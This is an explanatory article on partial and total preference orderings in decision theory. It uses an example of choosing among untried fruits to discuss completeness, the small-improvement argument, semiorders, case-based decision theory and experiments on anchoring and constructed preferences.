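# Partial and Total Preference Orderings When Options Are Unfamiliar

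## What is a partial preference ordering?

A preference ordering ranks options by how good an agent, such as a person, household or committee, considers them to be. Decision theory, economics and parts of moral philosophy build on such rankings. They usually assume a total ordering, in which the agent either prefers one of any two options or regards them as equally good. In a partial ordering, there is at least one pair of options for which the agent does neither. Such gaps seem plausible when the agent has never tried an option, since it is hard to rank something before knowing what it is like.

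The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a particular agent's judgment of the value of one item relative to another. Someone who prefers apples to pears is not claiming that apples are impersonally better. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Missing comparisons are hard to find under that definition, because a person who has to choose will pick something. Most economists did not follow Samuelson, according to the encyclopedia. Partial orderings are easiest to understand on the older view, which treats preferences as mental states and choices as evidence of them. On this view, a person can also choose without a preference, as when a guest who has not ranked the fruit takes the nearest piece because the host is waiting.

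### One relation and what follows from it

Ana has eaten apples all her life. She has never tasted durian, a large spiny fruit from Southeast Asia with a notorious smell, or salak, a small one with brown, scaly skin. She has five fruits in front of her: a crisp red apple, a crisp green apple, a bruised apple, a durian and a salak.

We can describe Ana's ranking using only the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. The statement x ≽ y means that Ana considers x at least as good as y. The other comparisons follow from this relation. Ana strictly prefers x to y (written x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent between them (x ~ y), or ranks them as tied, when both hold. She has a preferential gap when neither holds. Ana's answers to two yes-or-no questions, whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x, sort the pairs on the table as follows.

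| Pair | Which is at least as good as the other? | Ana's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple and green apple | Each | Indifference |
| Either crisp apple and the bruised apple | Only the crisp one | Strict preference for the crisp one |
| Any of the apples and the durian | Neither | Preferential gap |
| Any of the apples and the salak | Neither | Preferential gap |
| Durian and salak | Neither | Preferential gap |

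Five fruits make ten pairs. Ana ranks the fruits in three of these pairs, all pairs of apples, and leaves the other seven unranked. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, suggest thinking of a person's preferences as the answers to a questionnaire about every pair of alternatives. Ana would leave seven questions blank. Her other three answers give only an order, so they don't show how strongly she prefers a crisp apple to a bruised one.

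A person may still be able to rank an unfamiliar option against some others. If the third apple were rotten through, Ana might well rank it below both the durian and the salak without having tasted either. But she has no way to rank the durian and the salak among fruits she would be content to eat.

A preference ordering is complete if, for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). It is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. A total ordering has both properties, while a partial ordering must be transitive but need not be complete.

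Even in a ranking with gaps, transitivity can fill in comparisons that the agent never makes directly. Suppose Ana tries the durian and likes it better than the red apple. She already ranks the red apple equal to the green one and above the bruised one, so she now prefers the durian to all three, and one tasting has filled three of her seven gaps. If she had liked the durian less than the red apple, the tasting would have filled only two. The durian would rank below both crisp apples, but its place relative to the bruised one would still be open.

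Transitivity also has critics. A standard counterexample, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may rate every neighbouring pair as equally good and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. This objection differs from the one to completeness because the drinker's judgements conflict with one another, while Ana has made fewer judgements and hers are consistent.

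Starting from "at least as good as" allows a ranking to be incomplete, because Ana can deny both that durian is at least as good as salak and that salak is at least as good as durian. If we started from "better than" and called two options equal whenever neither is better, every ranking would be complete by definition. Ana's durian and salak would count as equally good merely because she prefers neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the logician Sören Halldén considered this definition in 1957 as one of two possible senses of "equally good". The other, stricter sense requires that the two options compare in the same way with everything else.

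Mathematicians use "partial order" more narrowly. In the standard definition, which the Swiss university EPFL gives in its online reference pages, a partial order is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself), transitive and antisymmetric. Antisymmetry means that if each of two items is at least as good as the other, they are the same item. Ana's tie between the red and the green apple breaks that rule because they are different apples. A ranking that is reflexive and transitive but allows ties is a preorder, and specialist work such as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* uses that term. In the debate about preferences, "partial" and "total" usually concern only whether the agent ranks every pair, and both kinds of ordering allow ties.

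### Lotteries and utility functions

Decision theory describes risky options as lotteries. A lottery yields different prizes with stated probabilities, such as a ticket that gives Ana a crisp apple with probability 3/4 and a bruised one with probability 1/4. A sure thing is a lottery whose single prize has probability 1. Completeness is far more demanding when the options include lotteries. Even two prizes give infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability between 0 and 1, and a total ordering has to place each of them relative to every other option.

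A utility function represents such a ranking by assigning a real number u(x) to each option x so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). In the usual theory, the utility of a lottery is its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. If a crisp apple has utility 10 for Ana and a bruised one 4, the ticket has utility 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 4 = 8.5. It therefore ranks below a crisp apple for certain and above a bruised one.

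A single function of this kind always produces a total ordering because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. So for any x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y), which means x ≽ y, or u(y) ≥ u(x), which means y ≽ x. The ordering is also transitive, because ≥ is transitive on the real numbers. If a modeller assigns durian a utility of 7, the model implies that Ana prefers durian to a bruised apple, and prefers both a crisp apple and the 3/4 ticket to durian. No number means "not ranked". Hence, as Cailloux and Destercke (2017) observe in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, none of the functions that the standard models allow can represent an incomplete relation.

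Completeness is necessary for a utility function but not sufficient, because some total orderings have no utility function either. Suppose someone ranks blends of juice by the amount of apple juice, and looks at the amount of pear juice only to break ties. This person can rank every pair of blends, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, that no standard utility function represents such a ranking. If the amounts can vary continuously, each amount of apple juice would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the different amounts of pear juice. There are uncountably many amounts of apple juice, but the line has room for only countably many separate stretches, since each must contain a fraction that no other contains.

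Before the twentieth century, economists largely took "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and held that a person prefers whatever yields more of it. On that view completeness needs little defence, because two quantities of the same thing can always be compared. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a numerical summary of it. This change removed the old reason for expecting every pair of options to be comparable.

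### Early doubts about completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its standard foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They stated axioms for ranking lotteries and proved that any ranking that satisfies them has a utility function of the kind just described. Completeness is one of the axioms, so the theorem assumes completeness and does not justify it. Leonard Savage's later system derives probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences, but Cailloux and Destercke note that it also starts by assuming that any two courses of action are comparable.

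Von Neumann and Morgenstern openly assumed completeness, asking readers to accept "for the moment" the picture of an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". Another passage, the epigraph of Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness* (2020), describes a preferential gap without using the term. In it, they called it conceivable, and in a way perhaps more realistic, to allow for someone who can say neither which of two alternatives is preferable nor that the two are equally desirable.

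Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory that allows incomplete preferences. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. He considered it, like other axioms, inaccurate as a description of real life, but he also found it hard to accept even as a norm, which set it apart from the others.

Cailloux and Destercke illustrate the difference between descriptive and normative models with a recruiter whose past decisions may turn out to be biased against some social group. A descriptive model should reproduce the bias because it is meant to match what the recruiter does, while a normative model should leave it out because it is meant to capture how the recruiter ought to choose. Ana's blanks show at most that completeness fails as a description of her. One could still hold that she ought to fill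 them in, but Aumann doubted this.

Aumann used examples to argue against completeness. Some questions concern highly hypothetical situations that a person will never face, and the person may feel unable to answer them honestly. Others are too complex for intuition to help. Sometimes a person can rank options only roughly. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefer the lottery once the chances are reversed, and be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the preference flips. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases. His question doesn't prove that rational preferences can be incomplete, since a defender of completeness can answer that these people have reason to think harder. But the defender still has to explain what a person gains from ranking options that may never be on offer.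 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example, in which someone who must choose one of five objects and knows which is best has no need to rank the other four.

The cocoa drinker also illustrates that a gap can have a size. Karni and Vierø measure this size for lotteries over money by the width of the range of sure sums that a person neither prefers to the lottery nor ranks below it. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss for £100 to any sure sum below £35, prefers any sure sum above £45 to the toss, and has no preference in between. The measure is then £10. For an agent with a total ordering it is zero, because the preference switches at a single sum.

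Gaps can also arise between options that a person understands. Karni and Vierø describe a patient choosing between a treatment that would give 20 more years of life at 70 per cent quality and one that would give 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but this settles the ranking only for a patient who already accepts multiplication as the right way to trade length of life against quality. The patient's difficulty is how to make that trade, and he may have it even if he understands both treatments perfectly well. Ana's difficulty, by contrast, is that she does not know what durian is like.

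Ana's gap may have a different source from the patient's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps by what could close them. Knowledge or reflection may uncover an existing complete ranking, a gap may be open to several resolutions with nothing determining in advance which will occur, or it may be impossible to resolve. Ana's first bite of durian might reveal a liking she already had, or it might create one that could have turned out otherwise. Gaps also raise the question of how to model an agent whose ranking no single utility function can represent. Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness, though in a weaker form. Whether a rational agent may leave the gaps or must fill them is still unsettled.

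## Is knowing little about two options the same as being indifferent between them?

If a host offers Ana the durian or the salak, she may answer "I don't mind". That answer fits at least three states of mind, though most people would call her indifferent. She may regard the two fruits as tied, as she does the red and the green apple. She may have a preferential gap between them. Or she may have a ranking but be unsure what it is. Perhaps she dislikes strong smells so much that she already prefers the salak, but she has never thought about it.

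In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield note that "indifferent" could describe anyone without a preference, but decision theorists usually reserve it for someone who rates two options exactly equal. They mostly avoid the word because they think these senses differ so much. The senses are easy to confuse when the options are unfamiliar, because someone who knows nothing about two fruits can't give a reason for taking one over the other, and neither can someone who rates them exactly equal.

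### Adding a coin

We can test whether Ana is indifferent between the durian and the salak by adding a coin to the durian and asking her again. The coin is a sweetening, meaning a small, clear improvement, because she would certainly rather have the durian with the coin than without it. If she was indifferent between the fruits before, she must now prefer the durian with the coin to the salak.

This follows from transitivity. Here d is the durian, s is the salak, and d⁺ is the durian with the coin. A tie means that d ≽ s and s ≽ d. Since d⁺ ≽ d and d ≽ s, we get d⁺ ≽ s. If s ≽ d⁺ were also true, then d ≽ s would give d ≽ d⁺, which contradicts Ana's strict preference for d⁺ over d. So s ≽ d⁺ is false, and d⁺ ≻ s.

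If Ana is as undecided with the coin as she was before, the fruits were not tied. Either she has a gap in her preferences, or she prefers the salak by more than the coin is worth to her and hasn't noticed. If she chooses the durian, we learn less, because the fruits may have been tied or the gap may have been narrow enough for one coin to close. A smaller coin would help tell these apart, since any improvement breaks a tie.

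Bales and his co-authors imagine that your mother is in the path of a flood and your father is in the path of an avalanche. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not to relatives of avalanche victims. Saving your father and getting the counselling is better than saving him without it, yet hardly anyone would choose whom to save on that basis. They also give an everyday example, in which someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic. If the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents, the picnic becomes slightly worse, but the person may still have no preference.

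Like the patient choosing a treatment, these choosers know their options well. People can also be ignorant of their options without having a gap in their preferences. Ana doesn't know what salaks taste like, but if she is offered two nearly identical ones from the same basket and one comes with a coin, she will take that one.

### The case for a tie

The example of the two salaks suggests that Ana ought to treat all untried fruit this way. Suppose she knew only the names of durian and salak. Any reason she could give for or against one would apply equally to the other, so she would have no ground for valuing them differently. If she values them equally, she should choose whichever one comes with the coin. Otherwise she would be turning down free money for a fruit she knows nothing good about.

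The argument is weakest where it moves from Ana having no reason to value the fruits differently to her valuing them equally. Symmetry rules out a strict preference, which would need a reason that favours one fruit. But it is compatible with both a tie, where each fruit is at least as good as the other, and a gap, where neither is. Symmetry implies a tie only if we also assume that Ana already has some value for each fruit.

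We don't need that assumption for the two salaks. If each has the same chance of being sweet or sour, they are the same lottery, and any lottery is at least as good as itself. A durian and a salak are the same lottery only if Ana describes the prizes as levels of enjoyment and gives each level the same probability for both fruits. Some theories have agents assign probabilities to their own tastes in this way, but an agent who can do so knows more than the fruits' names. Ana also has different information about each fruit. She has heard about the smell of durian and can see the scales on the salak, and she may be unable to say which should worry her more.

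Even if Ana's ignorance did make the durian and the salak tie, that tie would differ from the one between her two crisp apples. She would give up something to taste the durian and the salak before choosing, but she has no such reason to taste the apples.

### A theory in which untried options tie

Untried options are also ranked equally in a theory that uses no probabilities. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people facing uncertainty judge an option by how well it has served them in similar situations. They intended the theory for choices so novel that the agent can't list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities.

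The agent has a memory M made up of cases. Each case (q, a, r) records a problem q, the act a that the agent chose, and the result r. A similarity function s(p, q), with values between 0 and 1, measures how much the present problem p resembles the past problem q, and u(r) is the utility of the result. The value of an act is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r),

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which the agent chose a. The agent picks the act with the highest total. If she has never chosen an act, there is nothing to add up, and its value is zero by definition. Zero therefore works as an aspiration level, the result that the agent counts on getting. Results above it count in favour of an act and results below it count against.

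Suppose Ana is at a market stall and remembers three occasions on which she ate fruit.

| Act | Remembered case | Similarity to today | Utility of the result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp apple | This stall, last week | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Crisp apple | A friend's kitchen | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Bruised apple | A train journey | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Durian | None | – | – | 0 |
| Salak | None | – | – | 0 |

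The crisp apple scores +1, the durian and the salak 0, and the bruised apple −0.5. Ana takes a crisp apple, but it turns out floury, a result worth −3. If the similarities stay the same and this case gets a weight of 1, the crisp apple scores −2 on her next visit. Both familiar options are now below zero, so she tries something new. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) point out in *Case-Based Optimization* that the choice among new acts is then arbitrary. If she picks the durian and gets a result of +1, she will keep choosing durian as long as its total stays positive, even if a salak would have given her +5.

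Whether Ana ever tries the salak depends on her aspiration level, H. Each case contributes s(p, q) · [u(r) − H]. If H rises from 0 to 1.5, her single durian is worth −0.5, the apples fall further, and the salak, still at zero, ranks first. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent who faces the same problem repeatedly can reach the best option in this way. The agent must keep moving the aspiration level towards the best average result so far, and must also keep pushing it above that average from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping. The share of choices that go to the acts with the highest expected utility then approaches 1.

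The theory is a plausible account of why people stay with familiar food until it disappoints them. It is weaker support for the view that ignorance amounts to indifference, because the tie comes from the convention that an empty sum equals zero. The convention also has an odd consequence for the sweetening test. Ana has never chosen a durian with a coin on it, so the formula gives that option a value of zero too. It therefore ties with both the salak and the plain durian, even though it is the same durian with money added.

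Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, themselves called the zero default "not very plausible" in some cases. Under that default, a house buyer would be no more likely to choose a house in a neighbourhood where she once lived than one in a neighbourhood she doesn't know, since she has lived in neither house. They therefore let the results of similar acts count towards the value of an untried one. If Ana once ate jackfruit with a result of +2, and jackfruit has a similarity of 0.5 to durian and 0.1 to salak, that memory adds 1 to the durian's value and 0.2 to the salak's. Her good past results with coins can now also count in favour of a durian that comes with one. Ties between untried options become rare, but the ordering still has no gaps, because the 1997 axioms include completeness. Another axiom makes all acts tie if every result in memory was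 neutral. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend it by pointing out that such a memory gives the agent no way to tell the acts apart. This is the symmetry argument again, applied to an ordering already assumed to be total.

The rest of the theory has some experimental support. In *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments with gambles that mimicked real-estate investments, and varied the past cases available to participants. The theory's predictions held except in one test, where the effect of a case depended on which other cases were in memory, whereas the formula adds up the effect of each case separately. The method didn't require the experimenters to know which result counts as neutral, so it doesn't test whether people value untried options at zero.

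### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have turned the sweetening test into an argument against completeness, the small-improvement argument. Applied to Ana, it has five premises:

1. Ana does not prefer the durian to the salak.
2. She does not prefer the salak to the durian.
3. She prefers the durian with the coin to the durian.
4. She does not prefer the durian with the coin to the salak.
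5. If she were indifferent between the durian and the salak, and preferred the durian with the coin to the durian, she would prefer the durian with the coin to the salak.

The last three premises imply that Ana is not indifferent between the fruits. Since she doesn't prefer either one, she has a preferential gap. This follows if she has these attitudes, but showing that a *rational* agent can have gaps also requires that the attitudes be reasonable. Someone who accepts the symmetry argument will object that she ought to take the coin.

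Gustafsson and Espinoza raised a different objection to that more ambitious use. They held that the argument's two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one of the premises removes the conflict.

The comparison may also be vague. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by the vagueness of "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". One fruit may be neither clearly better than another nor clearly not better, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. On one theory of vagueness, a statement is true only if it stays true however we sharpen its vague words. Every way of sharpening "better" ranks one fruit above the other or ranks them equally, so it is true that the durian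 is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the salak, although none of the three is true by itself. It is hard to say whether that amounts to a complete ranking.

The objection is strongest for someone like the patient, who lacks only a precise exchange rate between length and quality of life. Ana could decide exactly how much sweetness, texture and smell should count and still be unable to rank the options, because she doesn't know how sweet the durian is.

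One could also object that Ana does have a ranking but doesn't know it. On this view, her introspection misleads her about the first, second or fourth premise, because she notices no preference and wrongly concludes that she has none. The coin alone can't exclude this. But while there may well be a fact about which fruit Ana would enjoy more, that is different from what she now prefers. Preferences are attitudes, and a fact about how she will react to a taste tomorrow isn't yet an attitude she has today. The objection works only if something in her present state of mind favours one of the fruits. That seems plausible if she detests strong smells, but much less so if she knows only the fruits' names.

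In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl make a more general case for hidden rankings, based on language. They argue that all comparative expressions in natural language obey a principle they call Comparability. Roughly, for any two things to which a comparative such as "at least as tall as" or "at least as good as" applies, at least one stands in that relation to the other. They acknowledge that philosophers, especially ethicists, have widely rejected the principle. If it is right, either the durian is at least as good as the salak or the reverse. Ana can accept that and still have no view about which, just as she can accept that one of two strangers is at least as tall as the other without knowing which. The principle is therefore a more direct objection to the claim that some options can't be ranked by how good they are than to the claim that people's preferences leave some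 options unranked.

### Thick ties

The remaining objection is to the fifth premise. Perhaps a small improvement can fail to break a tie. R. Duncan Luce made this point in 1956 with a row of coffee cups much like the one that critics of transitivity use. For such cases he defined orderings called semiorders, which combine an ordinary utility function U with a threshold δ, the smallest difference the agent notices. The agent prefers x to y only if U(x) − U(y) > δ.

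An agent of this kind can satisfy the first four premises. Let δ be 1, and let the durian be worth 7, the salak 7.8 and the durian with the coin 8.2. The two fruits differ by 0.8, which is less than δ, so Ana is undecided between them. The coin adds 1.2 to the durian, which is more than δ, so she prefers the durian with the coin to the durian alone. But the durian with the coin is worth only 0.4 more than the salak, so she remains undecided between those two, although every option has a definite utility.

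Part of the reply concerns what counts as a tie. Here the agent prefers the durian with the coin to the durian alone, but not to the salak, so the two fruits are hardly equals. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) adapt Luce's idea by counting two options as tied only if, for any third option, the agent can tell either both or neither of them from it. The durian and the salak fail that condition, so a thick tie becomes a gap caused by poor discrimination.

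Poor discrimination also has testable limits. If the durian and the salak differ by at most δ, any improvement worth more than 2δ must make the durian clearly better. Suppose Ana prefers a durian with 10p to a durian without it. Her threshold is then less than the value of 10p, and if each penny is worth the same to her, 20p should settle the choice between the durian and the salak. If she is still undecided at £5, a fixed threshold can't be the reason. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers similar arguments that replace the small improvement with a very large one and at first sight look more promising.

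Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, studied thick ties in a setting where a ranking certainly exists. They showed 113 people pairs of lines, one always 240 pixels long and the other between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Participants knew that one line was always longer, and the longer the line they picked, the more money they could earn. In half of the trials they could leave the choice to a computerised coin flip. All but 21 participants did so at least once, but not consistently. Each person saw each pair five times with the coin flip on offer. In 518 of these sets of five, the person used the flip at least once, and in only 3 of them every time.

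When participants had to pick a line themselves and the difference was a single pixel, they chose the longer one 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. One option was better, but they couldn't see which, so their answers look like indifference or a gap. Fruit is different, because an experimenter can't measure which option Ana ought to have picked. The result is still a reason not to read much into a single "I don't mind", since the same person will often answer differently when shown the same pair again.

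### Finding gaps in what people choose

A single choice can't reveal a gap, but Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that a pattern of choices across several menus can. Their test relies on interchangeability: if two options tie, they must compare in the same way with every third option, so anything better than one is also better than the other, and likewise for anything worse. This need not hold for options separated by a gap. The condition is close to Halldén's stricter sense of "equally good", and Bales and his colleagues define equality of value in the same way.

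The durian with the coin can serve as the third option. The table lists what Ana might be willing to take from each menu.

| Menu | If durian and salak tie | If there is a gap that the coin does not close |
|---|---|---|
| Durian, salak | Either | Either |
| Durian, durian with coin | Durian with coin | Durian with coin |
| Salak, durian with coin | Durian with coin | Either |
| All three | Durian with coin | Salak or durian with coin |

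The choices in the right-hand column break a standard rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, if Ana is ever willing to take the durian when the salak is available, then she must be willing to take the durian from any menu that includes both and from which she would take the salak. On the full menu, she would take the salak but not the plain durian. Eliaz and Ok replaced this rule with a weaker one, which requires Ana to be willing to take the durian from a menu only if, for *each* option she would take from it, she has somewhere been willing to take the durian when that option was available. She has never been willing to take the plain durian when the sweetened one was available, so her choices satisfy the weaker rule. An agent who breaks the standard rule but obeys the weaker one behaves like someone with a partial ordering.

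The test can miss gaps. If the only options are a durian and a salak, they count as interchangeable whatever Ana thinks of them, because there is no third option to tell them apart. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference (2016)* makes the general point that the interchangeability condition places no extra restriction on choices, since any choices that some partial ordering can explain also fit one in which interchangeable options tie. Choice data can therefore expose a gap between two options when the choices involving them follow different patterns, but if the patterns match, calling the options tied is partly a convention.

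Ok and Tserenjigmid extended the test to people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next, and considered three reasons for the variation. An indifferent person has a total ordering and varies only among the options she ranks highest. An indecisive person has a partial ordering and varies among the maximal options, where an option is maximal if she prefers nothing else on the menu to it. An experimenter has a total ordering and usually chooses the best option, but sometimes tries a worse one, and does so less often the lower she ranks it.

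The right-hand column of the table restates one of their examples with different details. In it, a person picks x over y half of the time and x over z half of the time, but always picks y over z. Indecision easily explains these choices, but ties alone cannot produce them in a total ordering, because x would have to tie with both y and z while y ranked above z.

Someone who ranks every option but occasionally experiments can be identified by comparing her choices across menus. Suppose Ana ranks crisp apple above durian and durian above salak, and takes the second-best item on the menu one time in ten. Offered only an apple and a salak, or only a durian and a salak, she sometimes takes the salak. Offered all three, she never does, because the salak is now third. If she sometimes took the salak because of a gap in her preferences that left it unranked against the other two, she would sometimes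 choose it from the full menu as well, since she would prefer neither of the others to it.

Passing one of these tests doesn't prove much. The test for indifference depends only on whether the person ever chooses an option, so someone who takes x over y 99 times out of 100 can pass it, even though a clear preference with an occasional slip would better explain those choices. Mistakes and changing tastes also produce variation in choices, and Ok and Tserenjigmid set both aside.

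Repeated choices create another problem when options are unfamiliar. Once Ana has eaten a durian, her next choice is no longer between two fruits she has never tried. An experimenter could avoid this by asking for all her choices first and handing over the fruit at the end. Another solution is to let people pick more than one option from a menu. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes an experiment designed to tell indifference from indecision, where 282 participants could choose multiple gift cards from a menu.

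### Tentative and assertive gaps

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of incompleteness. A gap is tentative if more thought or information may close it, and assertive if we hold that it is permanent. Ana's gap looks tentative because she could learn how each fruit tastes, but that may not close it. Durian is rich and custardy, while salak is crisp and sharp. After tasting both, she may still be unable to weigh richness against sharpness, just as the patient can't weigh years against health. Her failure to rank the fruits may therefore have two causes, and tasting them would remove only her lack of information.

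We could find out by repeating the coin test after Ana has tasted both fruits. If she now prefers one, or if any coin decides between them, tasting them has enabled her to compare them. If a coin still doesn't decide it, unfamiliarity was not the whole explanation, though tasting them more might still help her make up her mind.

If the gap in her preferences is tentative, she has a reason to ask for a sample or put off the choice, but if it is assertive, neither will help her rank the fruits. Sampling is harder for some options. A person deciding whether to emigrate can visit the new country for a month, but a short visit is a poor guide to living there for twenty years. Such a gap may be tentative in Sen's sense and still be unresolved when the person has to decide.

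## Do people have stable values for things they have never tried?

If a stallholder asks Ana what she would pay for a durian, she will probably name a price, even though she has never eaten one. She may be reporting a value she already had, or she may have made up a figure to answer the question. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme possibilities in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* In the first, people hold ready-made values on almost any issue, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. In the second, they hold a few basic values, such as staying healthy or not wasting money, and have to work out their view of anything new from those. A view that someone works out in this way when asked is called a constructed preference.

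The issue matters for public policy because governments want to value things that nobody sells. In contingent valuation, researchers ask people how much they would pay for some public benefit. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic) lists wetlands protection, groundwater, cleaner water and forest wildlife among the things valued this way. Few respondents have thought about what a wetland is worth to them in dollars.

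A constructed preference can be stable. Someone who reasons carefully from the same basic values might reach the same answer every time. The preference becomes unstable if the answer depends on something irrelevant to those values.

### Bids and social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their US social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Each student then wrote down the most they would pay for each product.

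The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could lead to a real purchase. For the second question, the experimenters drew a random price, and the student bought the product at that price if it was below the maximum they had written down. Students who overstated their maximum might have to pay more than the product was worth to them, and those who understated it might miss a bargain.

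Participants in the top fifth of social security numbers would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. For the cheaper wine, the averages were $28 and $9. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people's later answers shift towards a number they have just considered. Across the six products, the correlation between the digits and the bids ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

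Students might have been unsure what the products sold for, so the next experiments used a high-pitched scream played through headphones, which had no market price and which people could try beforehand. After hearing 30 seconds of it, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the smallest payment for which they would listen again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some had first considered, hypothetically, whether they would repeat the experience for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, the 50-cent group for 60, and people who had considered no figure for 44. The difference between the groups did not shrink over nine rounds of pricing, though one might expect it to if people were discovering a value they already had.

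Unlike Ana, these listeners knew exactly what they were pricing. They lacked only a settled rate for trading discomfort against money, and the patient choosing a treatment had the same problem with a different trade-off.

Ariely and colleagues tested whether listeners had taken the figure as a hint, for instance about a small risk to their hearing. They had 44 people price three different unpleasant sounds, considering a different figure before each one. The figures were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third sound everyone had seen all three, so their order should not have mattered if they were only hints. But people who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started with 90 asked for 63, so the first figure still had more influence than the latest one.

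In that experiment, people's yes-or-no answers depended much more clearly on the amount of money once they had put a price on something. At the first question, 55 per cent of those considering 10 cents said they would listen again, against 73 per cent of those considering 90 cents. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. By the third question, the shares were 41 per cent for 10 cents and 82 per cent for 90.

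### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the level of a person's valuations is arbitrary but later valuations are consistent with the first. In the sound experiment, people asked for about 28 cents to hear 10 seconds of the sound, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. In the product experiment, more than 95 per cent of people valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better-rated wine above the other bottle, whatever their social security numbers.

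They suggested that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a buyer's range is $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one, and someone offers her the ordinary bottle for $25. Her range doesn't determine her answer, but she has to give one and, for whatever reason, says yes. That answer works as a precedent, much like a remembered case in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. She must also accept the rare bottle at $25, and the most she says she would pay for each bottle must be at least $25. If she had refused the ordinary bottle, she would have ended up with a different but equally consistent set of prices.

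Orderly choices are weak evidence that someone had values beforehand. A person who remembers all her choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. Demand curves are no better evidence. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that consumers who choose at random from what they can afford will still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, because they can no longer afford the combinations that contain most of it. Choice tests that look for gaps in a preference ordering across several menus can also miss them. If Ana fills a gap arbitrarily at the first menu and sticks to her answer, her later choices will look like those of someone with a total ordering.

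People can value things consistently only where they notice a connection between them. Ariely and colleagues cite a survey that found no statistically significant difference between what people would pay to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario and what they would pay to clean up all the polluted lakes there. They also cite an experiment in which people priced small and large quantities of toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. Quantity affected prices 2.5 times as much when the same person priced both amounts as when different people priced each.

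The way a question is asked can reverse a ranking. In one experiment, one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, while the other would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more favourably, but people who saw them side by side preferred the second. Few people know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for a district, but anyone can see that 5,000 is more. Unfamiliar options often have features like this, which are hard to judge without something to compare them with.

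It is less clear how much of a person's ranking is arbitrary. In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, 90 people used three digits of their social security numbers as the first price they considered. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and those below it asked for $3.55. They then ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that a carton of milk had gone off. The digits had no detectable effect on where they ranked it. People may therefore have had a stable ranking of annoyances even though the digits affected their prices.

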